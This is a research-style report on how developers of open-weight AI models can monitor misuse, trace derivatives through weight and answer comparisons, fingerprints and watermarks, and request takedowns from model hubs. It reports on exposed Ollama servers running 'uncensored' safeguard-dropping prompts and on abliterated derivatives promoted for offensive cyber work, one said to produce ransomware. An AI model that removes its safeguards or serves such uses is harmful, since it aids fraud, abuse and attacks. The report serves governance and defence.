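The law can also stop a developer from confirming a suspicion about a derivative of its model. The obvious way to test a suspicious image model is to ask it for the prohibited images. When those images would depict child sexual abuse, generating them can be a crime even for a tester. Mai and colleagues found no exemption in the United States that would let approved organisations run such tests. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to authorise testers, but the scheme was not yet operating when they wrote.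 A developer may therefore have to rely on the derivative's description or pass its suspicion to the authorities.

A developer can also find some uses of its model by searching public code. Programs commonly load an open-weight model by name, so a search for "gpt-oss-120b" on a code-sharing site will turn up projects built on it, and the surrounding code often shows what they are for. Security firms that analyze malware may find a model's name in the same way. The search misses private code and renamed copies, and it doesn't work well for finished websites. A participant in NIST's workshops noted the lack of web standards for identifying which sites use AI and which models they run.

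### Traffic on hosted versions

A developer that also hosts its open-weight model can study the requests users send to the hosted version. If fraudsters use that version to write fake invoices, others are probably doing the same with downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of inference but concede that indirect methods "do not close the visibility gap", although they can alert a developer to whole classes of misuse.

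Evidence from a hosted service has the same bias as evidence from a staged release, because people who want to avoid monitoring can download the model instead. Modified versions with the safeguards removed also attract requests that few people would send to a hosted model that refuses them. Even on a hosted service, the developer may not understand what it sees. Rao and colleagues cite Anthropic as saying that Clio, its tool for summarising how people use its models, cannot definitively establish the intention behind a request, and that Clio's findings may not carry over to systems with other capabilities and users.

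A developer that does not serve its own model, such as OpenAI with gpt-oss, cannot directly see how people use it. Companies that host the model for customers can, but the developer learns what they see only if they share it. Hosts' activity logs may contain personal data that they cannot legally share without consent, and the hosts may have promised business customers privacy.

### The scan of exposed Ollama servers

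The largest direct survey of open-weight models in use came from outside the companies that make them. In January 2026 SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, published *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, which maps machines connected to the internet. They looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet.

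Over 293 days the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% of the hosts were in China. The total is cumulative, not the number of hosts open at once. The scan found 36% of the hosts only once. About 13%, or some 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

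Each host that answered could list its models and some of their settings. Meta's Llama family was the most common, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. The order was the same whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or the days on which hosts appeared. Just over 48% of hosts advertised that their models could call tools, meaning they could run functions or contact other software. At least 201 hosts, about one in 870, used a standard "uncensored" prompt instructing the model to drop its safeguards. SentinelLABS call this a lower bound because they could read only the prompts that hosts exposed.

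Formats that compress each weight to four bits made up 72% of the compression formats observed, compared with 19% for the 16-bit format. A developer that tests refusals only on its full-size model is testing a version that few of these users run. It could add the popular compressed formats to its tests without learning anything more about the users.

The scan cannot show misuse, because it let the researchers see which models a host offered but not who used them, what they asked or what the models produced. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use strangers' machines to produce spam while the owners pay for the electricity. This is plausible, but the study does not report how often it happens.

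The sample also leaves out everyone who kept Ollama's default setting, used other software or put the machine behind a firewall. A careful criminal operator would probably do at least one of these things, so the 201 "uncensored" hosts are a poor basis for estimating how common such use is among people who run models privately. The published ranking groups models by family and does not separate Meta's own files from other people's derivatives of them.

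SentinelLABS concludes that security teams and authorities can often observe activity without being able to identify the person responsible. Depending on the method, it could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the hosts. Meta would have the same difficulty identifying people if it ran the scan itself, and it has less power than the authorities to ask an internet provider for a name.

### Threat reports and user reports

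AI companies that host models publish reports on the criminals and state-backed groups they catch, and security companies publish their own findings about malicious tools. A developer can easily read these reports, which contain evidence it could not collect itself. Casper and colleagues' examples of misuse came from outside investigators like these. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery online, documented the use of modified image generators, and a security researcher identified language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

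A hosting company's report covers only abuse of its own service, and a security company can investigate only the attacks it hears about. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that victims of an attack may lack the expertise to recognise that AI played a part. Workshop participants also said that companies have few incentives to report incidents and treat much of the relevant information as proprietary.

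Developers have the most control over user reports, because they decide how easy it is to send one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives people who find security flaws in the company's systems detailed instructions, a key for encrypting sensitive details and a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. The company excludes "model safety issues" from the policy and gives a separate email address for them. Someone who discovers a dangerous derivative of its Inkling models can therefore write to that address, but the policy does not offer them the same instructions or legal protection.

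Confusion about where to report problems extends beyond one company. A participant in NIST's workshops asked where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and said the answer was still unclear. People also don't report problems when reporting is a burden or when they don't know they can. Another participant said pop-up surveys don't solve this because most people ignore them and the rest are unhappy.

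Developers of open-weight models also face the obstacle that the person harmed rarely knows which model to complain about. Mai and colleagues observe that people who share AI-generated images seldom disclose how they made them. A student who finds a fake nude picture of herself online may go to her school, the social network or the police. She has no reason to write to the company that trained the base model, even if it has an excellent reporting form.

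### How military use of Llama came to light

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), published by Reuters on 1 November, reported that six Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama. The researchers came from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. Meta's terms prohibited using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

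The researchers had described the work themselves in an academic paper. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather intelligence and answer military questions, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper did not state whether anyone had deployed it. ChatBIT's training set contained only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean".

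*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), published the same day by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, describes more cases from Chinese journals. Researchers at a state aircraft maker had used Llama 2 in simulations of radar jamming, and researchers at an arms manufacturer had explored using it for simulated forces in training exercises. Another journal paper examined how Llama-based models could help the police.

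Meta's director of public policy told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The company also said it took measures to prevent misuse. In a longer version of the Reuters story, the Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Meta dismissed the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model as irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI.

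Neither Reuters nor Cheung credits Meta's own monitoring with any part in the discovery. In its published comments, which answered a reporter's questions, Meta did not mention an earlier investigation. The company may have known privately, but neither account suggests that it did.

Meta could not see inside the academy's computers, but it could have found the papers. Reuters dates the ChatBIT paper to June 2024, and Cheung cites one from March, so the work had been in print for five to eight months. A researcher who read Chinese and searched defence journals for "Llama" would have had a good chance of finding it. The same search would not have found a group that kept its military model secret and published nothing.

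Outsiders who had the papers still struggled to identify which model the researchers had used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but give its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Cheung also mixes details of the two models.

A developer also needs to know who is using its model, not only what it is used for. Three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that US national security agencies and contractors would use Llama, although its licence excluded military applications, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. After that, Meta would have to know who was running a military program that contained Llama to tell whether it had approved the use. The following July, RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, still described enforcing the military ban as a challenge.

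Police investigations can reveal private use that journalists and developers miss. Mai and colleagues give the example of an abusive image on a seized device. If the image carries a watermark, a hidden signal that some models add to their pictures, investigators may be able to tell which model produced it and whether the suspect made it or downloaded it. But the police have no general reason to tell the developer, and a public trial may come long after the offence. NIST's participants similarly complained that incident monitoring in general depended too much on news coverage.

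### Whether partial signals can show trends

Defenders of post-release monitoring can reply that a developer doesn't need to see every user. If a signal misses roughly the same share of activity each month, a rise in the signal still indicates a rise in the activity. The Ollama scan offers some support. The average number of models per observation rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year, and the leading model families ranked in the same order under every counting method. Mai and colleagues also cite research that tracks changes in the techniques and targets of nudification services, which make fake nude pictures of real people. A developer could use such findings to decide which abuses to test for before its next release.

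The argument is sound as long as the missing share stays about the same, but that share often changes. Suppose a hub lists 1,000 adapters for making nude pictures of real people, then bans them, and a month later lists 200. If 700 of the missing adapters have moved to a messaging channel, the number in circulation has fallen by 10%, while the number on the hub has fallen by 80%. A sudden jump in download figures may also come from a change in the counting rule, because Hugging Face lets developers of software libraries propose which files it should count.

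Participants in NIST's workshops worried about the "streetlight effect", searching where data is plentiful instead of where the problem is likely to be. Download counts are the most plentiful data on open-weight models but among the least informative about harm. Reading hub pages and foreign journals takes more staff time, but both have turned up misuse.

Trends also reveal widespread misuse better than misuse by a few people. Thousands of people making fake nude pictures will leave adapters, sample images and complaints, and a developer that looks regularly could notice within weeks. A small group that downloads a model once to plan an attack is hard to detect this way because it adds only one or two to a download count in the millions.

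## Tracing a derivative back to its source model

A developer that hears of misuse still has to determine whether its own model was involved. The evidence may be a file on a model hub, a chatbot on a website, or only a piece of text.

Anyone can recognise an exact copy of a file by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. But changing a single weight produces a completely different checksum, so this does not work for derivatives. To trace a derivative, an investigator can read what the uploader declared about the model's parent, infer the parent from the model's weights or answers, or look for a mark that the developer planted before release.

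### What uploaders declare

Hugging Face has a field where uploaders can name the parent model and say whether the new one is, for example, a fine-tuned model, an adapter or a quantised copy, but many leave it blank. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 36.0% of model producers and 22.1% of model users reported that links to parent models were often missing. Around three in ten in both groups also cited the lack of a standard file format for recording lineage.

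Declarations still identify the source of many models. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, collected the public records of 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories in October 2025. They extracted 1,033,781 links between models from the parent field, the text of model pages and model names that suggested a parent. In a sample judged by GPT-5, about 94% of the extracted links were correct, and the method had found about 94% of the links that existed. It correctly assigned no parent to only 69% of the models that had none.

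A developer could use such a map to list thousands of its model's derivatives, but the list would miss any whose uploaders hid the parent model. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), other accounts repackage each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times, so the developer would have to find those copies too.

### How restrictions on use get lost

Xu and colleagues built their map to find out what happens to restrictions on use as models are modified and shared again. A developer's licence can forbid surveillance or military use, but the weights don't carry the licence with them, so whoever uploads a derivative has to state the terms again. The study started with 1,916 models that had no parent model and had licences restricting harmful uses, then traced 133,812 of their descendants through up to ten generations.

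The share of descendants that still showed such a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 59% would show it after one step, 20% after three and 7% after five.

The researchers also asked how often an outsider could work out from public records which terms applied. This was possible for only 38% of models one step from the source. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share first drops below their chosen threshold of 20% there. The term somewhat understates the problem, since the terms were already unclear for most models one step from the source.

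Much licence information is lost because uploaders leave it out. RedMonk's *hugging face licensing* (2026) found that almost 70% of models on Hugging Face carry no licence. Some uploaders also replace the original terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes derivatives that switched from a non-commercial licence to the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Licence terms are also lost when people build applications with the models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that 0.4% of software repositories kept the obligations of the specialised AI licences on the models they used, while *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) put the survival rate of such licences at 4.2%. Although these figures differ tenfold, both are too low for a developer to rely on the licence surviving.

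Hubs could reduce the problem. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which a model with no stated terms inherits them from its ancestors. The rule made no difference until hubs applied it to more than half of the models with no stated terms, because many model families have no stated terms anywhere. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence, with a restrictive default, worked better. At 75% enforcement, this moved the horizon from seven steps to about twenty on average.

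The study measures only what was visible on one hub at one time, and a restriction missing from a model's page may still be legally binding. It also leaves out restrictions lost by derivatives whose parent model the researchers could not identify. Many popular models have no such restrictions in the first place. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found permissive licences on 61.4% of the 500 models it examined, and custom licences with use policies on 17.8%.

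### Comparing weights

An investigator who can download the suspect model can test where it came from instead of trusting its page. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) devised a test that relies on the order of a model's hidden units, the thousands of small calculating elements inside each layer. The order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections would not change the model's answers. Training starts from random numbers, so similar units in two separately trained models would be in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order.

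The test works as follows.

1. The investigator starts from the null hypothesis that the two models began training from independent random weights.
2. From the same layer of each model, the investigator takes a table of weights in which each row belongs to one hidden unit, and measures how similar every row in one table is to every row in the other.
3. An algorithm pairs the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
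4. The statistic is the rank correlation between this pairing and the original order. It is 1 if the first unit pairs with the first, the second with the second and so on, and close to 0 if the pairing is random.
5. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that high if the null hypothesis is true. The investigator combines the p-values from all the layers into one.

In a layer with five hidden units, a random pairing would match perfectly one time in 120. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a moderately orderly pairing is extremely unlikely between unrelated models.

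The p-value is exact if the two models share an architecture and the developer trained its own model with a method that treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. The protection against false accusations holds regardless of how the suspect model was trained, which helps when its maker will not cooperate. The test is less reliable at detecting derivatives, because someone could make one look independent by rearranging its hidden units after fine-tuning.

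Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter Llama. It identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. For the related pairs with Llama 2 that they list, the p-values were too small for a computer's standard number format. One of the derivatives, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's original amount.

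They then built a second test to handle models with different architectures and attempts to hide a model's origin. It pairs hidden units between the two models twice, each time using a different set of internal signals, and checks whether the pairings agree. Any harmless rearrangement of the units should reorder both sets of signals in the same way. The test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models looked like valid p-values. It still detected a Llama 2 derivative after the researchers retrained any one of its 32 main processing blocks from scratch. It also correctly treated two models as unrelated when they had the same training data but different starting weights.

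Neither test can tell whether one model was derived from the other or both came from a common source. If two companies fine-tune the same Llama model, their models will match each other even though neither company copied the other. The tests also miss distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers, because the new model has its own random starting weights and is therefore independent by the definition in the null hypothesis.

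### Comparing answers

If the suspect model is available only through a website or an API, an investigator has to work from its answers, and simply comparing them with the source model's can mislead. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the next-word predictions of CodeLlama, a derivative of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models did.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare a suspected derivative with its possible parent and with control models known not to be its parent. They send every model the same short, random prompts and record only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each answer. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation. Nearly any model will complete "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement there is not evidence that two models are related.

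Suppose, in an invented case, that a suspect chatbot gives the same first token as its candidate parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, or 62%. Ten control models agree with the suspect less often, and the closest manages 41%. The null hypothesis is that the candidate agrees with the suspect no more often than that control does. Pooling the two rates gives 51.5%, and the usual test for comparing two percentages gives

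z = (0.62 − 0.41) / √(2 × 0.515 × 0.485 / 1,000) ≈ 9.4.

The gap is more than nine times what random variation would typically produce, and the p-value is far below one in a billion. The investigator repeats the calculation for the other nine controls. Because running ten tests raises the chance of a false alarm, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005, the next at most about 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The investigator declares a match only if all ten tests pass.

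If the closest control had reached 60%, z would have been only about 0.9, and the same 62% would have proved nothing. A control could score that high if it were itself an undisclosed derivative of the candidate.

All the models have to answer the same prompts, because otherwise the candidate might score well just by getting easier ones. Shared prompts also let us compare the models prompt by prompt. Suppose the candidate and the closest control both agree with the suspect on 330 prompts, the candidate alone agrees on 290, and the control alone on 80. If neither were closer to the suspect, the 370 prompts that separate them should split about evenly. A split of 290 to 80 gives a z of about 10.9, which is even stronger evidence than the two percentages. Nikolić and colleagues' test uses only the percentages.

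They tested the method on two collections of models from Hugging Face, more than 600 in total. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the matches it declared were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true derivatives. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also more false matches, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to derivation. For example, two medical models trained on similar material may often agree even if neither descends from the other.

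Accuracy depended heavily on the controls. With only four controls chosen at random, the share of correct matches fell to 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied one. But nearly all the declared matches were correct when the researchers named the candidate parent in advance, as a developer would when checking one suspect against its own model.

Nikolić and colleagues studied models with at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b has, and assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method, also assumes no evasion.

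Both approaches are more practical for checking a suspected model than for searching a whole hub. A developer that ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on two million unrelated models could wrongly flag 100,000 of them. The weight test can use a far stricter threshold, but it needs every model's files. Casper and colleagues say that mapping a hub the size of Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods. They add that existing methods mostly assume a model has a single parent, although models merged from several parents are increasingly common.

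### Marks planted before release

A developer can make a model's derivatives easier to identify by giving the model a fingerprint, a secret question to which it learns a particular reply. The developer can then check a suspect chatbot by asking it the question, without seeing its weights. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) combines a random secret with a simple instruction to form the question, and reports that the reply survives extensive fine-tuning.

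A watermark can be a pattern in a model's weights or in the text or images the model produces. Output watermarks are particularly useful for tracing misuse, because an investigator may have the harmful text but not the model that produced it. Hosted services can add the pattern while generating an answer. Anyone running downloaded weights can switch that step off, so an open-weight developer has to train the pattern into the model.

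Later changes can weaken it:

- **Further training.** *OpenStamp* (2026) followed four watermarks while training Llama-2-7B on up to about 60 million more tokens. All four became harder to detect, though the paper's own design held up best. Zhu and colleagues' weight test, by comparison, still recognised a model after 750 billion tokens, although it needed the model's files and the watermark detectors need only its text. After training on instructions, a watermark may also stay strong in general text but fade in answers to users.
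- **Merging.** Averaging a marked model with others dilutes the pattern. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports a design that survived every merging method its researchers tried, including several merges in a row.
- **Compression.** Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which quantisation or pruning (cutting out parts of a model) made watermarks undetectable. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) therefore includes 4-bit and 8-bit copies in its tests. That is a sensible choice, given how common 4-bit models were in the Ollama scan.
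- **Distillation.** A secret reply is unlikely to pass to a new model unless the secret question appears in the training material. A text watermark has a better chance, because models can learn to write watermarked text from examples, but what they learn tends to fade with more training.

It is unclear how many developers use provenance techniques. Casper and colleagues found no mention of them in the technical reports for popular open-weight models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. They caution that a developer may use a technique without reporting it. Developers would have reason to keep a fingerprint secret, since anyone who knew the question that triggers it could block the reply.

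### Llama3-V, Pangu and a leaked model

Two public disputes show how hard it can be to interpret a match. In May 2024 three student developers, two of them at Stanford, released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images, and said they had built it cheaply on Meta's Llama 3. Users soon noticed that its structure and code closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University.

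A weight test on the language part of the two models could not have settled the matter, because the Chinese team had openly built its model on Llama 3 too. The test would have shown the models to be related even if the students had copied nothing from MiniCPM. The most persuasive evidence was that both models could read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo slips held at Tsinghua, and made many of the same mistakes. Llama 3 could not have supplied this skill, because MiniCPM's developers had scanned and labelled the slips themselves and had not published the data. The skill therefore pointed to MiniCPM as the source, although its developers had not added it for that purpose. Two of the students apologised and their team took Llama3-V down.

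The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE did not end that way. In July 2025, days after Huawei published the weights, an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that the company had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights varied in each layer of both models, and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' layer-by-layer results. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation, saying that it had developed and trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips and that some of the code drew on open-source work under the relevant licences.

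A correlation of 0.927 is not decisive, because two smooth curves over a few dozen layers can correlate strongly if both models follow common design and training habits. Interpreting the figure requires knowing how often unrelated models of similar design score as high, and a handful of comparison models cannot establish that. The denial does not settle the question either. Zhu and colleagues' second test suits this kind of case better because it works across architectures and looks for matching units instead of similar overall statistics.

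Their method performed well on Miqu-70B, a model of disputed origin that leaked online in early 2024. Mistral's chief executive later said that the company had retrained it from Llama 2. The first weight test gave a p-value near zero for Miqu and Llama 2, but 0.57 and 0.54 when the researchers compared Llama 2 with two other models of the same size and design.

### From a model to the person who used it

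Even a conclusive match does not show who ran the model or why. If Meta had obtained the weights of ChatBIT, the Chinese military tool, it could have confirmed which Llama model the researchers used, but not whether any army unit had used the tool. An uploader's account also does little to identify the model's users, since thousands of strangers may have downloaded the file.

Evidence for the source model is weaker still when investigators have only the harmful output. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a test for whether a text came from a particular model or its derivatives, which looks for traces of the order of the model's training data. The developer needs a record of that order, and the test requires either a great deal of text or retraining several models, so a single fraudulent email would not be enough.

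A match between a derivative and its source model does not show that the source model supplied the harmful ability. Someone may have added it by fine-tuning, in which case any capable base model might have worked equally well. The developer can learn more by testing both models on the same harmful tasks, with the source model's refusals removed. If the source model also succeeds, the developer has a problem to fix in its next release. If only the derivative succeeds, the person who modified the model probably added the ability, but the match may still support a request to the hub to remove the file.

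## How takedowns from model hubs are requested and decided

A developer that has traced a dangerous derivative to its own model must ask the model hub to remove the file, because the developer cannot delete it from another user's page. The hub's staff decide, and each hub sets its own rules. Hugging Face is the most useful hub to examine because its rules are public and, according to NVIDIA, people share more than 3 million models there.

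### From a report to a removal

Any user can report a Hugging Face repository (an upload's files and the page that displays them) from a menu on the page. Hugging Face's *Moderation* lists four reasons to choose from: an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or something else. The user then describes the problem. The form has no separate category for the developer of the parent model, so a developer that wants a safeguard-stripped copy of its model removed would file the same report as anyone else.

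Each report opens a public discussion. Other users can add evidence there, which helps if the uploader has disguised where the model came from. But the uploader can also read the discussion, and may copy the files elsewhere before anyone acts. A woman who finds a model trained on her face would have to say so publicly. Copyright complaints go to a separate email address.

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company to remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion" if it has a concern. A developer can therefore ask for a removal that no law or licence supports, and the company is free to agree or refuse. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes weighing the tensions in each context, with discussion across the company and its community. According to *Announcing our new Community Policy*, Hugging Face also tries to settle conflicts between users and repository authors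 collaboratively, so a complaint may lead to an edited page.

If staff agree with the complaint, they can delete the content, disable access to it, or suspend or close the uploader's account. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* records that they can also "unrank" a model. This milder step leaves the model online but presumably makes it harder to find. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company's legal address or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

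US copyright law requires the complainant to identify the material and doesn't require the host to search for other copies. In July 2025 journalists sent Hugging Face links to models for making deepfake pornography of celebrities. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed some of them, did not ban the prolific uploaders, and left up many similar models from the same accounts. In that case, at least, staff seem to have worked only from the list they received. A developer that wants every copy removed will probably have to find the copies itself.

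Outsiders may learn little about the decision. EU law generally requires a host to give the uploader its reasons, but that explanation needn't go to the person who complained or the developer of the parent model. GitHub, a site for sharing code, publishes the copyright notices it acts on, so anyone can see who asked for what.

### Copyright notices

Copyright complaints follow the quickest procedure. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website can avoid liability for what its users upload if it promptly removes material after a valid notice. The website doesn't have to work out who is right, so it has good reason to remove the material before any dispute is settled.

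The uploader can reply with a counter-notification. Hugging Face passes a valid counter-notification to the complainant, who then has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive of the hub's rules. If the complainant doesn't sue, the site is generally expected under the Act to restore the material.

A developer that does sue may have to prove that copyright protects weights at all. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* explains that copyright requires a human author and that there is no settled precedent on weights. Courts accept that people write source code, but a training algorithm, not a person, sets the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. A developer could argue that its staff selected the data and designed the training, but a court would have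 to decide whether those choices amount to authorship of the weights.

The hub will usually have removed the file before the uploader responds, so the doubt matters mainly if the uploader objects. The developer must then risk a ruling that could weaken its claim to every model it owns.

### Meta's leak and Mistral's leak

Meta requested takedowns in March 2023, soon after it announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models. It had offered the weights only to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence. Within about a week, somebody shared the weights as a torrent, a download that users pass directly to one another, and posted the link on the message board 4chan. People then uploaded copies to Hugging Face. On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove some of these copies as unauthorised distribution, and it complied.

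On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository that held a script for downloading the weights from another site, but not the weights themselves. GitHub disabled the repository the next day. Meta's position was that it had given none of the uploaders permission to share the model, so it did not need to show that anyone had used it for harm.

Mistral responded differently in January 2024, when an anonymous account uploaded to Hugging Face Miqu-70B, a model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's hosted models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked the old model. On the model's page, he suggested that the uploader might consider attribution but did not ask for the file's removal.

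The leaked model was already out of date, so Mistral probably had little to gain from trying to get it removed, and public credit may have helped the young company more. Any copyright claim would also have been more complicated than Meta's, because Mistral had started from Meta's weights.

Both companies were dealing with copies that nobody had permission to publish. The case is harder when someone removes the safeguards from a deliberately released model and uploads the result, because the uploader usually has permission to publish it.

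### What permissive licences leave to invoke

Apache 2.0, the licence on gpt-oss, lets anyone redistribute a modified copy if they pass on the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. MIT, another common licence, requires only that people keep the copyright and permission notice.

Someone can therefore remove gpt-oss's refusals and upload the result, and they will comply fully with the licence if they include the required text files. If the uploader forgot a notice, OpenAI could complain, but the uploader could add it in a minute without changing the model. Apache 2.0 also doesn't grant the right to use the developer's trademarks, except to describe the work's origin. At most, that might force the uploader to rename a misleadingly named derivative.

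A copyright notice would be a weak basis for removing a derivative that complies with the developer's licence. The uploader could answer that the developer had authorised the copy, and the Act makes people liable for damages if they knowingly misrepresent material as infringing.

Some developers publish a use policy alongside a permissive licence. *Current Model Cards* finds that the two conflict and that the licence often overrides the policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the 500 popular models in the paper's sample. Their model cards don't refer to the policy, so many people who download the models will never see it, and US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users had no notice of. Only 21.2% of all models in the sample had a use policy that the card or licence pointed to.

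Developers have a reason to accept this weakness. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open source software, does not approve licences that discriminate against particular fields of use. A licence that bans hacking or surveillance therefore can't get the Initiative's approval, and users' lawyers have to review its unfamiliar terms.

A custom licence gives the developer stronger grounds for requesting a takedown. Meta makes its use policy part of the Llama licence, and the policy for Llama 3.2 forbids removing the model's safety measures. If someone uploaded a version without them, Meta could cite a specific breach when asking the hub to take it down. Meta gave up those grounds for Muse Glimmer by releasing it under Apache 2.0.

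Even a good clause can be hard to enforce in court. Someone who accepts the terms on an access form has plainly agreed to them, but someone who downloads a derivative from a third party may have agreed to nothing. The developer could still claim copyright infringement, since that person would have no valid licence, but the claim would depend on whether copyright protects weights.

A hub can act on another company's terms without a court order. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder of Hugging Face removed one such model, saying that making models for "political purposes" breached the terms of separate software behind it. The co-founder also cited the hub's own rule against impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up, so staff did not apply these rules to every similar upload.

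### Abuse imagery

Hubs have the least discretion over child sexual abuse material. US law requires online services to report apparent cases once they know of them. Hugging Face bans all sexual content involving minors. It also has a clause, apparently aimed at Australian users, that requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" beforehand to minimise the risk that a model could generate such material or pro-terror content.

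Most of these laws were written to cover pictures, and a model file contains none. A sample image on a model's page may therefore be clearly illegal while the legal status of the file itself is less certain. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 addresses this with an offence covering image generators made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. A developer that can't lawfully test a suspected derivative of its model can still send the hub and the police the page's description and the evidence that the file was derived from its model.

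The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires covered platforms to remove a non-consensual sexual image of an adult within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This may remove a sample image from a model's page but leave the model available. Hugging Face's written policy goes further because it restricts sexual content "created without explicit consent" and, as ConductAtlas records, lets staff moderate new kinds of content with consent as a core value.

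Staff still have to decide what a model is for. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* described models that Civitai, an image-model hub, had banned under pressure from payment processors. Users had re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, where Civitai's ban didn't apply. The article acknowledges that a model of a real person's likeness produces sexual content only if a user prompts it to. Whether such a model breaks the rules therefore depends on evidence about its purpose, such as its name, description and sample pictures.

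### The October 2026 removal

The same problem arises with models that could help with cyberattacks. According to ConductAtlas's record of the policy, Hugging Face restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as well as content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action". But the policy does not ban removing safeguards in itself, and a person can remove a model's refusals without designing it for any of these purposes.

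The hub's automated checks don't resolve the question either. According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, a partner company scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download. The scan protects the person downloading the file but doesn't test whether the model would write ransomware on request.

If Z.ai objected to a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed, it would have to ask Hugging Face to apply its own rules. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August 2026 under a licence that noze's *GLM-5.3* describes as close to MIT, apart from one clause with a threshold of 10 billion dollars. That clause is unlikely to affect a hobbyist who removes the refusals. Before the release, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly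 as good at hacking* (2026).

In early October, Hugging Face removed a GLM-5.3 derivative whose uploader had advertised it as abliterated (modified to suppress refusals) for offensive cyber operations. A month later, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the same uploader still had other unrestricted models on the site. One was another modified GLM-5.3, which the uploader said refused fewer than one in ten harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it.

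The label alone doesn't seem to have decided the matter, because Stokel-Walker found other accounts still openly offering models for offensive use. The makers of one model said they had tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, programs that record what a victim types. A rule based on labels would also be easy to evade, since an uploader could remove the mention of an attack from a model's title without changing its weights.

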